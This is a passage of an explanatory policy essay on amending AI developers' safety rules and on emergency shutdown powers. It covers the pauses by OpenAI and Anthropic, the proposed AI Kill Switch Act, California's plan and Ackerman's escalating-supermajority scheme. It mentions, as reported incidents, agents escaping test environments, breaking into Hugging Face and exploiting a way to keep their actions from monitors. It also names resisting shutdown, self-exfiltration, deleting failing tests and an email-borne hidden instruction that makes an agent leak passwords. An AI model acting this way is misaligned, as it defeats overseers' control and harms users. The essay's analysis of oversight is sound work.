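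The documents that describe how models should behave have even less formal protection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, invites revision but names no body that must approve changes. Anthropic asks its own models for comments on the text, but they have no vote. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also contain no amendment procedure. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. That is about as fundamental as an edit can be. OpenAI also said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, so rewriting such a document is no use in an emergency.

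Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers much the same dangers as the Anthropic and OpenAI policies. Under its 2025 versions, internal governance bodies review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. The framework does not specify who must approve changes to it.

| Document | Proposes changes | Approves them | Must be consulted | Emergency track or higher threshold |
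|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neither |
| Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Neither |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Not specified | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Neither for amendments |
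| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 editions) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Neither |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Neither |

The companies may have stricter internal rules than these, but outsiders can't hold them to unpublished rules. None of the published rules requires users' consent, even where a company has asked the public for ideas.

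OpenAI's entry in the table may soon be out of date. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and its next model, Astra, was approaching the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had also introduced new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20% according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

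Six weeks later the new rules were still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November it had put some of the new practice in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them.

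OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by then. Its practice had changed before its written rules did, and the practice it has described is stricter than the earlier one. But the word "may" leaves a lot unspecified. If managers can choose which decisions the advisory group sees, the group is a weaker check than one that must see them all.

Neither company's board can change rules set by law. OpenAI covers its obligations under laws such as the European Union's AI Act in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, which can go further than those obligations. OpenAI's leaders can rewrite these voluntary practices whenever they like.

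### An unauthorised edit to Grok

A procedure also has to work in practice, and xAI's didn't. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball or television. xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised, broke its internal policies and had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes.

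Changing Grok's prompt formally required more than one person's agreement, but one person could do it alone. In response, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers 24 hours a day.

Those were sensible steps, but within two months Grok was posting praise of Hitler. xAI traced this to a code change that fed old instructions to the chatbot, which it said was live for about 16 hours. A review that covers the prompt can miss a change made elsewhere with the same effect. This is a serious problem for any approval threshold on rule changes, whether or not the voters work for the developer. The threshold has to cover every way of changing the system's behaviour, and only the developer's own engineers are likely to know them all.

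### The pauses of 2026

If developers never stopped unless somebody made them, the case for their discretion would collapse. In 2026 they did stop.

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, so the written rules did impose a requirement on OpenAI at an awkward moment.

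OpenAI also gave its own staff some power to stop work quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a system that aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the affected activity. This is the closest any of these companies comes to an emergency track. But it is an operating practice, so management can presumably change it without amending any public document.

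OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not disclose the restart until 23 October. It also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

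OpenAI imposed and lifted these pauses itself, and it does not appear to have said who made either decision. No outsider had to agree that the repairs were good enough. The day before OpenAI disclosed the restart, two independent safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier that year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

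Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The company had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and was using the time to put more technical staff on safety and security. It would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on later models in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He added that the company would extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress by January, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

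Amodei called the delays costly, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days before. So it's hard to maintain that a developer will always put the next release first. The pauses are weaker evidence about emergencies in deployed systems, because nearly all of them affected models that customers did not yet have, so no hospital or payroll depended on those models. OpenAI's stops also came after its models had got out of their test environments.

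### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A body able to bind itself can usually unbind itself too. Anthropic supplied the plainest example in February 2026.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a firm commitment, worded in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety measures kept the risks acceptably low. Anthropic removed that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest standards are now among the recommendations. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those standards on its own.

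Anthropic's main reason, given in the current version of the policy, is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also came to regard fixed lists of required controls as too rigid, because it could not say in advance which safeguards a future model would need.

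Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic must then make an equally strong case or delay.

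Both duties depend on knowing a lot about rivals, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Neither applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to pause would have mattered most. A company that can easily wait may do so without a promise, but one under pressure may need a promise to make it wait. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it already had that freedom before it gave up the obligation.

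The company offers more openness in exchange. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the new risk reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such reports, and the earlier policy offered nothing quite like them. But publishing a warning doesn't stop the company from proceeding.

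The change was legitimate in at least two respects, since Anthropic followed its amendment procedure and gave its reasons publicly. But it withdrew the promise through the same procedure it used three months later for minor changes to terminology. An entrenched pledge might have required the Trust's consent or a year's notice to withdraw. Either requirement would have made outsiders more confident that Anthropic would keep the pledge the first time doing so became difficult.

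OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reports. The change split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing an updated framework at all. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone, which Anthropic says it fears.

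Critics also doubt that staying at the frontier does enough good to support Anthropic's argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practice. For example, job candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety measure, and competitors then copy it. He still considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants the industry to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to lead also makes the others race. He argues that because the best practice on offer is still "woefully inadequate", spreading it doesn't justify speeding everyone up. He grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when this hurts the company.

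The critics have the stronger argument about promises. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do harm, and a policy that forced a company to make the world more dangerous would be strange. But if a developer may drop a commitment whenever it decides that keeping it is unwise, people outside the company are relying on its judgement rather than the commitment. The record of 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to trust that judgement about a bad update or a delayed release, but much less reason to trust it about stopping a deployed product when the customers would go to a rival.

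Anthropic's own reasoning suggests that company discretion is not enough. If competition makes a unilateral promise impossible to keep, the remedy is a rule that also binds competitors. In its policy, the company accepts this and recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and asks for legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve itself.

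## Let government order a stop first and review it afterwards

A law can bind every developer at once, which no company can do by restraining itself. Some supporters of legislation want it to include an emergency power that would let officials order a dangerous system stopped within hours. Courts and legislators would review the order later.

### Why officials should hold the power

An AI system can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, it can endanger patients who never accepted the developer's terms of service and can't remove its directors. Even conscientious managers have no right to decide how much danger those patients should bear for the sake of a product. Governments, which voters can remove, already make such decisions about aircraft and medicines.

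There are also some emergencies that one developer can't stop alone. Anthropic found in June that rival models could do what Fable had done, so anyone who wanted that help could get it elsewhere once Fable was gone. A government could order every company whose models have the same fault to fix it or suspend the affected capability. Lutnick restricted only Anthropic's models, so he didn't use that advantage.

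American officials have no power written for AI, so they have to rely on cooperation or use a law made for something else. That same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest because the administration asked it to, as Perez recounts. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. An executive order on frontier AI, signed about a week before the Fable order, stated that it did not authorize mandatory approval of new models.

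The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the general form of the argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about American security policy after the attacks of September 2001. In their view, measures that make people safer often reduce their liberty, so a government should accept a larger loss of liberty when the threat is larger. They think courts and legislatures are badly placed to judge how much liberty to give up in a crisis. Judges have little access to secret intelligence, and their procedures are slow. In ordinary times the delay is tolerable because the procedures catch mistakes, but in an emergency it may do more harm than the mistakes would. Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges should defer to the executive until the emergency is over.

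Posner and Vermeule accept that officials sometimes panic or act from bad motives, but argue that this happens in normal times too, and that a judge who second-guessed officials during a crisis would probably do no better.

Their point about speed applies to AI, but their point about knowledge does not apply well. A government fighting terrorists holds most of the secret intelligence, while officials dealing with an AI system depend largely on companies for their evidence, as they did in June. The argument is therefore a good reason to let officials order a stop quickly, but it gives little reason to accept their account of the facts for long.

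Another, older objection comes from *Enemy Aliens* (2003), in which the law professor David Cole argued that governments in a crisis tend to take liberties from foreigners first, because foreigners can't vote. The June order fits that pattern because Lutnick aimed it only at foreign nationals.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. The company would have to build the means of stopping its system and use them when ordered. Officials would have no switch of their own and no direct access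 to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates the system or builds it into another, offers it to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

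The revenue test could leave out the newest models. If it applies to each system separately, a model is exempt until at least the year after its release, however dangerous it is. Fable had been out for three days when Lutnick acted and had earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could adopt a broader reading by rule, counting a company's income from all its large systems, but Congress could more easily fix the wording now.

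An order requires a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

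The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that such an incident "has occurred". This power is narrower than the one described by Brad Carson, whose organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill. He said the bill empowers the government when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. But three of the four incidents are warning signs that need not involve damage, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt.

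The fourth is very broad. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, so this behavior could satisfy the definition even though nobody would call it a national emergency.

At the same time, the definitions may miss both events that prompted the bill. The sponsors said in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), that the bill addressed the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and the Fable order. But a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. The requirement that the company already offer the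 system to outsiders is harder to get round.

The Fable case fits no better, because the public record contains no sign that Fable resisted shutdown, hid anything from its monitors or caused damage on that scale. Even an official who believed Sacks's account of a working cyber weapon would have struggled to name a covered incident.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has to agree, so the approval threshold is one.

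The company must then take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That may mean suspending particular accounts, cutting off users, stopping the model from producing output or shutting it down. The bill lists milder steps separately, among the technical abilities the Secretary should consider requiring companies to have. These include throttling the system, disabling one capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

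The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing those technical rules, but the bill does not expressly require this for emergency orders. Whether an order is proportionate depends on the incident. If a hospital relied on the model, a careful Secretary would still weigh the harm of switching it off.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. It also exempts the company's non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so much of the evidence for a stop could stay secret after the danger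 has passed.

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failing to answer counts as refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week from the order and receive no reply. It could also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order within 60 days. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, so a company with a strong argument might get relief before a final judgment.

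The bill gives these rights only to the company. Customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have to find another legal route.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company whose system earns more than about $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, could lose more by obeying than by paying the larger fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

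As introduced, the bill has no expiry date for orders and no procedure for restarting a system. Even with a well-meaning Secretary, a company that repaired the fault in the second week would have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration. It could challenge the original order in court, but the bill would not entitle it to a decision on whether the repaired system was safe to run. Anthropic regained access in June by negotiation, and a company under this bill might have to negotiate too.

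According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democrats' fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The next Congress may be friendlier. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and sees some signs of bipartisan supermajorities for kill switches. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster (prolonged debate used to block a vote). President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat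 in favor, that would require eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

### California's version

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. But in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken out of test environments, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways of requiring one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

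The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom announced on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Under the proposal, the developer would be responsible first for containing a fault, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the trigger would be compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect at once, before a court reviewed it, and the developer could ask the court to suspend it until the review was finished.

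Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance. That investigation could be useful, but the office is part of the governor's administration, so it would be a weaker check on other state officials than a court.

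California's trigger is better suited to an emergency than the House bill's because officials could act on evidence of what is about to happen. It also requires a graver danger. Existing state law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in a single event. If legislators kept that definition, an accident that killed 20 people could justify a federal order but might not justify a state one. The duty to lift an order partly fills the gap in the House bill, although someone would still have to decide when the danger is over.

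The experts also paid more attention to whether a stop would work. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes shutdown plans that developers would prepare with cloud providers, covering training, autonomous agents and users' access. Independent testers would periodically check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Models already running on independent outside servers would still be hard to disable, according to the report. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Current state law and the House bill allow 15 days, by which time an emergency power would be of little use.

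Anthropic had proposed going to court first. The company told Newsom in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. This would bring in someone independent before users lose anything, and American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. In June, officials had nearly a full day between Amazon's warning and the formal order, which was probably long enough to ask for one. An attack already under way is harder to handle this way because even a few hours could matter. A law could allow officials to act alone in that case and require them to go to a judge in all others.

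The report is a set of recommendations, and California officials have no such shutdown power today. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Powers that already exist

Other governments have gone further, but usually with powers poorly suited to an emergency. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, whether a power to order a halt, a duty on private companies to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to stop. The seven are the European Union's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and a Californian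 statute on labelling AI-generated content. Only the European act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation, rather than suspending a service or withdrawing a licence.

Article 93 of the AI Act is the only binding provision Perez found that covers the general-purpose models that other products are built on. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the fine grows with turnover, it is a more credible threat to a very large developer than a fixed sum. But the Commission's power concerns whether the model stays on the market.

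European law has separate rules for stopping a system. High-risk AI systems must have a stop button or something similar, and the organisation using the system assigns people to operate the button. No public authority may order them to press it. National authorities can make companies correct, withdraw or recall systems that break the rules, but may give them up to fifteen working days to comply, which is about three weeks and slightly longer than Fable was off the market.

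Korea gives its officials a more direct power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency could demand a stop that the system was never designed to perform. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it.

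A newer Korean law on AI, which took effect in January 2026, did not fix this. It lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions the older shutdown function only in a provision for funding research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to a complete scheme. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall. None of the forty instruments fully specifies how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The House bill would at least cover preserving evidence.

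### Misuse and delay

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the American power immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. Because AI systems carry information and speech, he thinks a compulsory switch would be extraordinarily dangerous if an official abused it. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears about speech, and because central control could become a single point of failure.

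The July attack supports Thierer on timing. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI did not discover that they were its own until four days later. During the attack, the Secretary of Homeland Security would not have known which company to give a stop order.

Even a correctly addressed order may stop only part of an agent. The model often runs on one company's servers while the program that gives it tasks and tools runs on another's. Perez points out that if the provider switches off the model, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. California's plan to involve cloud providers would help with this, but no stop can reverse payments or changes to records that the agent has already made.

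Thierer's timing objection is weaker when a danger lasts for days and the developer won't act. If Sacks's account is right, that happened in June, and Anthropic did obey the order. A government power to order a stop is a poor first response to a fast attack, but it could still end a stand-off with a developer.

Lieu and Moran wrote before Thierer's criticism appeared, so they answer him only indirectly. They say the government needs "clear authority and process", and that the Commerce Department had to use an export law awkwardly against Anthropic's models. They also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll is evidence that voters want this ability to exist, but not that they would let a cabinet secretary decide when to use it.

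The sponsors have a good point about misuse, because the June order showed that officials can act even without the power the House bill would create. Unlike Lutnick, a Secretary using the bill would have to identify a listed incident, choose a proportionate measure and explain the decision to Congress.

But the bill would add this power without taking the older ones away. A Secretary in a political quarrel with a developer could rely on the broad definition of the fourth kind of incident, since almost any capable agent will at some point do something its developer didn't intend. If no incident fitted, the Commerce Department could still send another export letter. Congress would protect much better against misuse if it narrowed that definition and barred officials from using export controls to get round the new procedure.

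## Allow emergency action only within limits set beforehand

Supporters of the fourth view accept that someone must be able to stop a dangerous AI system within hours, but they want a law that sets the limits of that power before anyone uses it.

Buchanan and Tullock's reason for agreeing on thresholds in advance also applies to emergency powers, since neither a minister nor a developer knows who will gain from the next dispute. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that American states' reforms of emergency powers were reactive and needlessly partisan because governors had already used the powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Gregory Schwab, in *Gubernatorial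 Emergency Powers* (2026), thinks many states also overcorrected, and that most of their new limits paralyse governors in a crisis without making them more accountable.

Limits set in advance can also save time. Chatham House, a London think tank, expects that a completely improvised response to an AI crisis would be too slow. It recommends that governments prepare powers to impose temporary restrictions, with defined triggers, judicial boundaries and strict transparency. Officials can act sooner if they already know which laboratory to call and which measures are available, and don't first have to find a statute that fits.

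After the attacks of September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman argued in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that politicians facing a terrified public will act regardless of the law. If civil liberties leave them no lawful way to respond, they will override those liberties with public approval. He would therefore allow harsh measures for a short time and focus on making sure they end.

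### What each limit prevents

An objective trigger stops officials from declaring an emergency for their own convenience. In *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman recalls that Indira Gandhi declared India's emergency in the 1970s after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing. He would require an actual attack that kills many people before an emergency could be declared, because security services always report serious threats and outsiders can't check secret reports.

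That trigger would be too strict for AI. Ackerman was mainly concerned with locking people up on thin evidence, which does far more harm than suspending most software. A reproducible test would be a better trigger. If an independent laboratory can make a model produce a working cyber weapon, officials needn't wait for someone to use such a weapon before suspending the model.

If officials must sign a written finding before they issue an order, they can't invent their reasons later. In March 2026, three months before the order against Fable, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department. But Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for the order, so outsiders had no document they could use to rule out that influence.

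Having one person declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers removes the temptation to declare one to gain power. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could propose a dictator and a consul appointed him, but the consul could not appoint himself. He would lose power to whomever he named, so he had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. A dictator could serve for six months at most. By Ackerman's count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them stayed past his term. For an AI system, a testing body could determine whether there is an emergency, and a minister could decide whether to issue an order.

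If officials must use the narrowest measure that works, they cannot remove a whole product over one fault without explaining why a narrower measure, such as disabling the model's programming tools, would not be enough.

An expiry date ends an emergency order even if nobody lifts it. The date does little if the official who issued the order can also renew it, so another body has to approve any extension.

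Banning changes to permanent rules during an emergency stops officials from using the emergency as leverage. Ackerman would forbid emergency authorities to revise the basic laws that organise the legislature, the courts and the executive. The Polish and Romanian constitutions forbid constitutional amendments during an emergency. An equivalent rule for AI would have kept the June settlement from covering future models until Fable was back online.

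Writing the conditions for restart into the original order stops officials from adding new demands after a developer has fixed the fault. It also protects the public from a company that declares its own repair a success.

Publishing an account after an emergency prevents secrecy from continuing once it is no longer needed. Ackerman wants a legislative inquiry that has an opposition chair and majority and would have to publish its report within a year of the emergency's end. The opposition has more reason than the government's own members to look for the government's mistakes.

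These limits depend on one another. Ackerman warns that a president can always hire clever lawyers to stretch a legal definition, so a well-worded trigger is weak unless somebody else can refuse to go along.

### A majority that has to grow

Under Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", the executive can act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or for at most two weeks if it isn't. After that, each extension needs more votes than the one before.

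| Stage | Length | Votes needed out of 100 | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week, or two at most | None | None |
| First approval | Two months | 51 | 50 |
| Second | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Third | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later extension | Two months | 80 | 21 |

The original essay allows two or three months for the first approval, while a shorter version in The American Prospect uses two months throughout. In the shorter version, Ackerman says he has no stake in the particular details. On the two-month schedule, an emergency that cannot win 80% support ends after about six and a half months at the latest.

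A supermajority requirement usually protects existing rules from change, but here the existing arrangement is an emergency, so a higher threshold makes the emergency harder to keep in place. A governing party with 55 seats could win the first vote alone, but would soon need opposition votes to extend the emergency. Ackerman expects an executive who can foresee this to use the powers more gently from the start. He also expects a majority party to find it harder to campaign as the nation's only saviour when the emergency depends on opposition votes.

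Ackerman recognised that an executive who needs 80 votes has a stronger motive to hide embarrassing facts than one who needs 51. He therefore proposed giving opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with complete and immediate access to government documents. Those committees would report to the whole legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary.

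Ending one emergency and immediately declaring another would get around the rising threshold. The threshold for a new emergency therefore falls on the same schedule as it rose. If the last extension needed 80% approval, a new emergency needs 80% at first, 70% after two months, and so on.

A fixed time limit would be simpler than an escalating threshold. Under Poland's constitution, the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, for up to 60 more. Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end even if the danger continues, which encourages officials to break the law. An escalating threshold would let emergency powers continue if almost everybody agrees they are necessary.

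### South Africa's 60 per cent

South Africa adopted a simpler version after apartheid, whose governments had ruled under prolonged states of emergency. Section 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (Acts Online, 1996) limits a declaration of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60%. Each extension can last up to three months, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before it votes.

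Ackerman called this a breakthrough but thought that one step was too few. The African National Congress then held 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats, more than the 240 needed for 60%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. A 70% threshold, or 280 seats, would have required it to win some of those votes. How well a fixed supermajority protects a minority depends on the last election. The party won only 159 seats in 2024, so the 60% threshold is now a much stronger check.

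Section 37 has other protections that would suit an AI law. Any competent court may rule on the declaration, on each extension and on anything done under them. A court must review each detention within ten days, and the state must give the detainee its written reasons at least two days before the hearing. If a court releases a detainee, the state can't detain that person again on the same grounds without first showing a court good cause. Parliament also can't excuse officials from liability for unlawful acts during an emergency.

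Yet a government can avoid all of this by using a different law. During the pandemic, South Africa's government declared a state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act. The opposition Democratic Alliance challenged the act in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*. One issue before the Supreme Court of Appeal was whether the declaration was in effect a state of emergency.

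Ackerman accepted this weakness in his own scheme. A president who has broader powers under other laws will use those and never ask the legislature for limited emergency powers. His remedy is for the statute that creates the scheme to also repeal or narrow those broader powers. For AI in the United States, that statute would have to deal with export controls.

### An invented suspension, day by day

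Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles email, bookings and invoices for 40,000 businesses, including several hospitals. The law lets a public laboratory make findings, a minister issue orders, and a 100-member legislature renew those orders on Ackerman's timetable.

On 1 March, a security firm reports that a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent send customers' passwords to a stranger. By noon the laboratory has reproduced the fault on three accounts and signed a two-page finding. At two o'clock the minister orders the company to cut off the agent's access to email. Bookings and invoices keep working, so the hospitals lose very little. The company may restore access only after the laboratory has tried the attack, and reworded versions of it, 1,000 times without success.

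On 2 March, the minister publishes the order and the reasons but leaves out the text of the attack. An opposition-led committee receives the full file.

On 4 March, the company tells a court that it has fixed the fault. The laboratory finds that reworded attacks still succeed 40 times in 1,000, and the judge leaves the order in place.

On 8 March, the order is due to lapse at midnight unless the legislature approves it. Members vote 90 to 10 to keep it, which extends it to 8 May.

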